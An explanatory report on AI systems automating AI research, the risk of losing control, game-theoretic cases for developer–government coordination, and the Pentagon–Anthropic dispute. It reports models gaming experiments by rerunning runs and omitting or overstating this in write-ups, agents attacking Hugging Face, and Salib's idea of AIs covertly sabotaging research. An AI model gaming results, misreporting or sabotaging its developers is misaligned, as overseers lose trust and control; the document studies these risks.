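# Coordination between AI developers and governments to keep control of self-improving AI

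## What recursive self-improvement is and how far it has come

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same, with little or no human work. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, writing that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". The idea remained theoretical for the next half century, as Conitzer notes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are now working towards it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in September in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor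 by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

No company had reached full recursive self-improvement (RSI) by early December 2026, but several had handed a large and growing part of their research to AI. OpenAI said it did not yet know how to reach full RSI safely.

### From assistance to a closed loop

Automated AI R&D is AI research and development that AI systems carry out, and it comes in degrees. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divided the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The tasks fall into six categories, which are deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing, and communicating the results.

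In full recursive self-improvement, AI carries out every step that leads to the next model. It proposes a change to the training method, writes the code, runs the experiment, judges the result and adopts the change, and the improved model then begins the next round. A model is still an assistant if a researcher asks it to fix a bug, reads the fix and decides whether to keep it. Current systems can already do parts of the full process. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. (Post-training shapes a model's skills and behaviour after it has learned from a large amount of text.) Luna was not a successor to Sol, however.

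It is unclear how much human involvement a process can have and still count as recursive self-improvement (RSI). At a workshop in October 2026, Conitzer's group asked whether a process is still RSI if people only supply the hardware or approve the proposed steps. If it isn't, a company could avoid the RSI label even while its staff approved changes they no longer understood.

### How the loop could weaken control

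Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Automating AI research could cause this gradually by weakening the checks people now make on each model.

The simplest part of the argument is that evaluators need weeks to write tests, run them, investigate odd results and fix the problems they find. If a successor is ready before they finish, the developer must either test less or hold the new model back while its competitors continue. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that the first company to automate could gain a decisive advantage, which gives it a reason to remove people from the process. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper imagines where this could lead, with a head of research still reading one AI-written report on a new model when the next report arrives.

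Fewer people would also understand the work. In Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, one employee had written no code for about five months, and another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Human code review had become a bottleneck at the company, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell and one team stopped holding them. These are sensible ways to save effort, but each moves some working knowledge from people to agents. Human approval of the finished work may then be a weak check. Conitzer compares it to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Experienced judges already tend to defer to the label, even though the program is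 simple.

A model that helps to build its successor can also pass on its flaws. It may write some of the training data and some of the tests, so a bad tendency that its developers have missed can shape what the next model learns and weaken the test that should have caught it. In its report, Anthropic describes the possibility that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models (behaviour at odds with what the developers intended) could compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

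Nobody has observed this chain from end to end, and the opposite could happen. Anthropic also considers it possible that well-aligned models would find safety methods that people have missed, or would be wise enough to halt development. OpenAI similarly says that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. But Conitzer argues that if people hand alignment research over to AI completely, building the system that takes it over will be their last alignment work, and he doubts that they could do it well without a clearer idea of what they are guarding against.

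The harm from losing control of an AI could be small or total. Stix and three colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found no consensus among existing definitions of loss of control. They therefore proposed three degrees of it, distinguished by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

| Degree | Harm | Containment |
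|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events | Relatively easy |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe, such as human extinction | None: the harm is permanent |

The boundaries between categories are rough. Stix and colleagues plotted twelve scenarios from the literature, using economic impact as a proxy for both axes. They excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain, so a future in which people survive but permanently lose their influence has no clear place in the scheme. The scheme still helps in judging how serious an event is. OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, would probably count as a deviation.

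The differences matter because lawmakers already use the term "loss of control". California's Senate Bill 53 lists it among the critical safety incidents that developers must report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk that is not necessarily irreversible. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control. A bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines it much more broadly, to include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. A company and a government could therefore both promise to prevent loss of control but mean events of quite different sizes.

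### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Anthropic's June report gives the best-known figures. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The 80% figure counts lines of code and doesn't measure who decided what the code should do. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. When the company polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would with no AI, and Anthropic thinks the true number was somewhat lower.

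The same report describes tests closer to research. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

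The models' judgement was weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

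By August, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means it completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and fully autonomous in none of the work that Anthropic measured. Claude did much of the rating, which is a reason to trust the trend more than the exact percentages.

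OpenAI measures how often its agents finish the tasks researchers give them. It published its latest figures on 18 November in its second *Research acceleration* report (2026). In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the rise could come from people learning which tasks to hand over. Success also varied widely by the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models. The agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, as The Rundown AI reported in *OpenAI says agents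 finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), but running time does not measure the quality of their work.

All these figures concern tasks that people had chosen. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested the whole research process. It gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access, and asked them to invent a new post-training technique. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But the technique slowed training, and at equal running times the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model claimed that it had.

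The models' write-ups are more worrying for control. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. In the write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol left them out. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person had to check everything, and a closed loop would not include that check.

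The test covers one problem, and stronger models have since come out. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did better, but they had probably seen the human method in their training data, so their scores are little evidence of an ability to invent. They still failed to match the human method, which suggests that they also had difficulty carrying out an idea. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on two case studies from the same year, similarly concludes that agents do well where success is easy to verify, which is not true of much AI research. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

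Google DeepMind, the third large Western developer, publishes less information of this kind. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and for accelerating AI research as not reached.

### Why more automation need not mean faster progress

A project can go no faster than its slowest necessary part allows. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole project speeds up by

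1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does nine tenths of a project's work ten times as fast, the whole project moves about 5.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not speed it up more than tenfold, because the remaining tenth of the work takes as long as before.

Computing power is one candidate for that remaining tenth. An agent can write an experiment in minutes, but running it still takes chips. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, and the company noted that its computing power had also grown a great deal. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other obstacles are removed. Data can also limit progress, because a model needs to learn from good examples or problems with checkable answers, and both are scarce in open-ended research.

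The dispute is over research judgement. OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop", and when the company sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with them. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he saw a helpful technology in Anthropic's evidence, but not "a great leap". The magazine also noted that Anthropic's report, which called for a coordinated option to slow down, came days after the company had filed confidentially to go public. Anthropic had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that agents are good at this work. AI also seems to be starting to contribute more of the ideas. OpenAI's staff said that Codex, its coding agent, had helped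 to generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic's three possible futures differ mainly in what limits progress. In the first, the trend stalls, either because more compute and data do not produce good judgement or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic includes this for completeness but thinks it unlikely. In the second, efficiency gains compound. AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results, and a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, full RSI, the pace of progress depends on available computing power and how quickly more efficient methods are found, and people mainly oversee and verify the work. Anthropic believes that the world is probably heading for the second, and the figures from later in 2026 fit that better than either of the others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic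 in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, which is a real acceleration but far less than eightfold. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had found most informative.

### Who holds what

The companies hold the models, the computing clusters, the staff who know how the training works, and most of the evidence of how far self-improvement has come. When Anthropic presented its September figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it remarked that the world cannot currently see what goes on inside AI labs. Much of the relevant activity is internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of a model before or without releasing it, so an outsider who tests only public products may not be testing the model the company uses internally.

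Governments can use the law to demand records, impose the same rule on every company in their territory and punish those that break it. Their intelligence services can look for projects that a foreign developer would prefer to hide, and their diplomats can make agreements with other states, which no company can do. A government can order every developer in its territory to stop training, whereas a developer can stop its own run immediately but not a competitor's. At present, though, governments would have to rely largely on the companies to learn when such an order was needed.

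## The argument for joint action, and its critics

Companies know how their models work and governments can compel, so supporters of joint action conclude that keeping control of self-improving AI needs both. Their argument has four premises:

1. Fast automated AI R&D raises the risk of losing control.
2. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.
3. Governments know too little about the work to act well alone.
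4. Companies have no authority to bind their rivals or foreign states.

Each premise rules out a simpler answer. If automation did not threaten control, there would be nothing to coordinate. If slowing down cost a company nothing, the careful ones could simply do it. Well-informed governments could write the rules themselves, and companies with authority over their rivals would not need governments. (As things stand, even willing American companies might break antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together.)

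### How supporters make the case

Anthropic made the argument publicly on 4 June 2026, in the report that gave its figures on how much code Claude writes. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree in advance what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

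Anthropic thought that compliance with a joint pause would be harder to check than compliance with nuclear arms control. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have built verification systems before, including for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but the inspections and trust took decades to develop. One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would achieve much less because it would mainly change who was in the lead.

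*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), published in September, makes a more detailed case for the first premise. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. It concentrates on software because researchers can use a better training method almost immediately, whereas new chips take years to design and make.

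A larger AI workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Chan and colleagues therefore ask which effect grows faster. They write *A* for the quality of AI software and *E* for the amount of research labour, and assume that

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more (or more capable) researchers, so *E* grows in step with *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), which keeps rising if λ is larger than β. Historical estimates from three areas of AI research average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten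 times today's pace after about a year and a half.

This calculation rests on thin data. For two of the three areas, the 90% range includes values at which progress would fade instead of accelerating. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. The formula leaves out limits on computing power and data. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if experiments need ever more computing power as the largest models grow, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an explosion. The evidence still supports their conclusion that the possibility is serious enough to prepare for.

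The remaining premises depend less on forecasts. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to limit the pace of AI development, citing "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab could slow down alone. On the third premise, Chan and colleagues add that existing reporting laws do little to reduce governments' dependence on the companies for evidence, because the laws either do not properly cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify what to report. As for foreign states, on 8 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

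### A worked example with two companies

A small game shows why two companies might race even if both would prefer not to. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Companies A and B each choose to race or to go slowly. If one races and the other doesn't, the leader gains 10 and the follower 2. If they choose alike, each gains 6. Racing also brings a risk of losing control, which would cost both companies 20 in place of those gains. The risk is zero if both go slowly, 10% if one races and 20% if both do. A company that races against a slow rival therefore has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 20, which is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. The other payoffs follow in the same way (A's comes first):

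| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 6, 6 | −0.2, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, −0.2 | 0.8, 0.8 |

If B slows, A does better by racing (7 against 6). If B races, A still does better by racing (0.8 against −0.2). B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 0.8, although each would have got 6 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions do not solve it, because one company's promise to go slowly gives the other no reason to keep its own.

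Racing is worth exactly 1 more than slowing, whatever the rival does, so an expected penalty above 1 makes slowing the better choice for both companies. The expected penalty is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of being fined, so a fine of 10 would work only if the authorities caught racers more than one time in ten. A government can impose such a fine, but its inspectors would probably need the companies' help to recognise a hidden training run.

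Now suppose that the risk is 20% if one company races and 30% if both do:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 6, 6 | −2.4, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, −2.4 | −1.8, −1.8 |

Each company now prefers to slow down if it is sure that the other will, but still prefers to race if the other races. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each company needs some assurance that the other will slow down, but neither needs the threat of punishment. In this example the assurance can be quite weak, because slowing down is the better choice if a company thinks there is at least about a 23% chance that its rival will too. Anthropic's promise to slow down if others verifiably did so is what a company would say if it believed it was in this second game.

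However, the two companies may disagree about the danger. If A believes the lower risk estimates and B the higher ones, A will race whatever B does, and B's best response is then to race too.

Nobody knows the real figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He did not say how much of that risk would come from a single company's racing.

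### Conitzer's analysis

At the October workshop on recursive self-improvement (RSI), some participants objected that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong model. Conitzer took up the question in his November paper. In his model, two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to press a button that starts RSI. Pressing it gives only that player a benefit of 1 but does expected damage *r* to both. A player who presses alone gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If both press and the damage adds up, each gets 1 − 2*r*.

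Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which a second RSI process adds no danger. This would be the case if RSI either always ends in disaster or never does, whoever starts it. If both press, each then gets 1 − *r*. His payoffs give these outcomes:

| Damage *r* | Damage adds up | A second process adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both press and both gain | Both press and both gain |
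| 3/4 | Prisoner's dilemma: both press and both lose | Both press and both gain |
| 3/2 | Neither presses, whatever the other does | Stag hunt |

In the first version, the prisoner's dilemma exists only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Above 1, pressing the button hurts the player who presses it, so a player who understands this would hold back without a treaty. The two-company example gives a different result at high risk, because the second racer adds only 10 percentage points to a risk that is already 20%. A company that expects its rival to race loses a lot by slowing down and makes the world only a little safer. If the second racer raised the risk to 40%, each company would get −4.4 when both raced, and slowing would be better whatever the rival did. Whether companies need a treaty to stop can thus depend on how much danger the second racer adds, and Conitzer thinks the truth is probably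 somewhere between his two extremes.

Conitzer illustrates the stag hunt with two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights candles, the other may as well do the same, since the house will burn down anyway if it is flammable. Conitzer finds it strange that both would light candles, because the natural starting point is for nobody to light any. The best explanation he can offer is habit. The tenants have always burned tiny candles without harm, and suddenly the only candles for sale are very large. AI companies may likewise expect everyone to press ahead with RSI because everyone has always pressed ahead with less ambitious work.

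This makes coordination look more achievable than the prisoner's dilemma does, and Conitzer believes people should be able to manage it. He says the button is a simplification, because a company can drift into RSI without making one clear decision. But people could create a clear decision by defining a red line. His larger reservation is that nobody yet understands the risks of RSI well enough to say that it is safe.

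### Whether AI systems would want to improve themselves

The law professor Peter Salib attacks an assumption behind many accounts of runaway self-improvement. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024), he argues that an AI able to improve itself would usually have good reason not to, because a more capable successor would threaten it much as it threatens people. (He uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

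Suppose an AI trained to make paper clips builds a stronger version of itself with a copy of its own goal. If each system gets credit only for the clips it makes, the two compete for steel and the stronger one wins. Giving both systems a shared goal would not necessarily help, because training often produces a goal that is close to the intended one but not the same. In one experiment, an AI rewarded for opening chests learned to collect keys, and kept collecting them when it had more than it could use. Similarly, the first paper-clip AI might have come to value bending wire, so a successor that learned to cast metal because it is quicker would be a failure by the first system's goal.

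In Salib's account, whether an AI holds back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. He thinks they will probably arrive in that order, from easiest to hardest, since most people can grasp the danger, few can improve the best AI and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human ability, at least if the AI systems get to decide. He also thinks AI systems might coordinate better than people do, for example by letting one another inspect their code.

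The events of 2026 do not fit this prediction well. Models that can explain the danger now do much of the work on their successors when researchers ask them to. Salib could answer that these models are not deciding for themselves whether to build a successor. His argument excludes tools that people use to improve AI, and he concedes that people could waste the pause by raising AI capabilities directly. But this concession leaves the first premise largely intact, because the companies are directing the automation now under way.

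In the hopeful part of the argument, Salib suggests that AI systems might stop people from building dangerous successors by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing false results. But an AI that secretly sabotaged its developers' research would already be out of their control, even if its reasons were good.

Others reject his starting point. The companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the older view in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* It argues that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so an AI that can improve itself probably will, though perhaps not in ways people would like. An AI might also find improvements that carry little risk for its goals, such as running faster. Salib accepts that better hardware would be a relatively safe way for an AI to improve itself, but says people would be more likely to notice, since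 the AI might need to build a chip factory.

Some critics of the first premise focus more on the companies' motives than on what an AI would want. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were all jumping on a "hype train", Scientific American reported. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company with commercial motives may still be right in its warning, but those motives give outsiders a reason not to let the companies design the checks alone.

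### Whether governments could do their part

Dean Ball has argued his views while working in government and at an AI developer. He was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and in June 2026 he joined OpenAI to lead a team on AI policy and internal governance.

In February, before that move, Ball wrote in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) that the United States was relying mostly on "faith in the frontier labs". He still opposed binding safety and security standards for the time being. He doubted that officials could design good ones and thought that trying would probably make the companies' practices worse. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he had said his main concern about AI regulation was getting locked into a "suboptimal dynamic".

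Ball proposed independent auditing instead. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, but nobody routinely checks whether the companies follow their own plans. Ball compared this to a law that made Walmart publish its accounts in a world without auditors. Private expert bodies could audit developers under federal oversight, and insurers could make an audit a condition of cover. He admitted that the industry might capture these bodies, that their fees might keep new companies out, and that audits could become a formality.

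In *On the loose*, published on 1 September 2026, Ball calls a loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act". He considers it inevitable that AI agents will earn money, rent their own computing power and run in so many places that nobody can shut them down. He wants an identification system that links each agent to a responsible person or marks it as having none.

His position had changed less than these two essays might suggest. Ball apologised in September for having kept quiet about such risks, which he had done partly because people who raised them were called "doomers", so some of the change was in what he was willing to say. He still expected an identification system to fail if the US government led the work, but he wanted government as a partner, which is a limited form of joint action. In OpenAI's *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), he had written that collective action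 on AI risks should be "as narrow and modest as possible". That preference also suits his employer, although he held similar views before he joined.

If officials are as poorly equipped as Ball believes, the third premise is correct, but a joint mechanism would have the same weakness. The White House's framework for voluntary testing of models before release gave some support to his doubts. Transformer reported in *A secret AI framework won't work* that the framework had alienated both safety advocates and opponents of regulation.

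A government might also deliberately misuse its part in a joint mechanism. Chan and colleagues warn that their own proposals, if badly designed, could let a government slow down every company except one it favours. In the first version of the two-company game, a penalty that applies only to A makes A slow down while B continues to race. A then gets −0.2, B gets 7, and the 10% risk of losing control remains. A company that feared such treatment would have good reason to resist the mechanism even if it wanted everyone to slow down. This fear was plausible in 2026, when the Pentagon had already singled out Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

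### The alternatives

A company can restrain itself faster than anyone can negotiate an agreement, and some have. OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic then disclosed a pause of several weeks after incidents involving its own models, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The second premise is therefore too strong if it means that no company can ever risk stopping. But these pauses were temporary, and a company loses little of its lead in a short pause. Companies have a worse record on longer-term commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). A July report by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the largest companies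 had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful. The institute's highest overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Ordinary regulation would bind every company in a country, including those that aren't worried. Two company leaders proposed versions of it in July, which Axios summarised in *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. It would test models before release, at first voluntarily and perhaps later under binding rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety testing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, dismissed Amodei's idea as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices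 that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

Tests before release would miss internal deployment, so Chan and colleagues suggest rules that also cover it. Companies would report how much of their research AI carries out, and outsiders might evaluate a model before its developer could use it internally. Auditors might work inside the companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Governments could also limit how much capabilities may increase within a set period. Such rules come close to joint action, since regulators could hardly write or apply them without the companies' data and staff. But governments would need an international agreement to bind developers in other countries.

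The most centralised alternative is a single project under government control. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI with human-level general abilities. A single project would end the race between domestic companies. In the first version of the game, the two companies' combined payoffs are 12 if both go slowly, 6.8 if one races and 1.6 if both race, so an owner of both would choose to go slowly. The government would also see everything the companies now keep to themselves.

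But the commission wanted its project to win a race with China, and merging the companies would turn a contest between firms into one between states. A single project would also remove the rivals who might expose its mistakes. And it would concentrate power, which worries Ball more than any other risk from AI. He argues that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that a state that could replace all three with machines would have much less reason to bargain with its people. In June he warned that a government monopoly on AI could lead to "very scary outcomes", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026). Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI who signed the July petition, drew a different lesson from the Manhattan Project. He feared that governments afraid of falling behind would accept catastrophic risks.

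## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from defence work. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use Claude for every lawful purpose. The dispute left an unusually detailed public record of a government punishing a frontier developer, though it had little to do with self-improving AI. Any joint mechanism to keep control of such AI would need the same two sides to share sensitive information.

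### From contract talks to a ban

The fullest account of the designation is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

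In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The Pentagon replied that the limits were unnecessary because military policy and the law already covered both subjects, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

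Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. (Pentagon officials put the deadline at 5:01, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).) If Amodei refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats conflicted, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

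At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that neither man's social media post cited a legal authority.

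OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time. Canadian Lawyer, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demands. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that soon leaked. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic. The employees argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in. Much as in the two-company game above, a company that holds out alone loses the contract, and the Pentagon gets what it wants from a rival.

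News reports date the designation to February or March, depending on which step they count. Hegseth announced it on 27 February. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote the four-page memo justifying it on 2 March. The formal determination is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. There were two designations under two different laws, and Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its brief that it did not receive the full determination under the second law until 19 March. Lin gives 5 March as the date of the order to remove Claude from Pentagon systems within 180 days, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's detailed summary of the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March.

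### What the law requires and what the label did

Congress passed the first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, because it feared that global supply chains had left military systems open to attack. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system to spy on or disrupt it. Before excluding a supplier, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. The Pentagon's rules also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. An exclusion applies only to sensitive national security systems, and the law gives the secretary no power over other agencies or contractors' unrelated business.

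Croxton (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government normally applies the label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments. In his memo, Michael instead based the case against Anthropic on its contract terms, its statements to the press and its ability to alter its models. Reuters called the designation unprecedented in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

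Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were among the federal agencies that cut off Claude or refused to authorise it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. Most of these losses did not happen, because Lin blocked the measures on 26 March. The administration then removed the labels at issue in her court and let government staff and contractors keep using Claude, as AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported.

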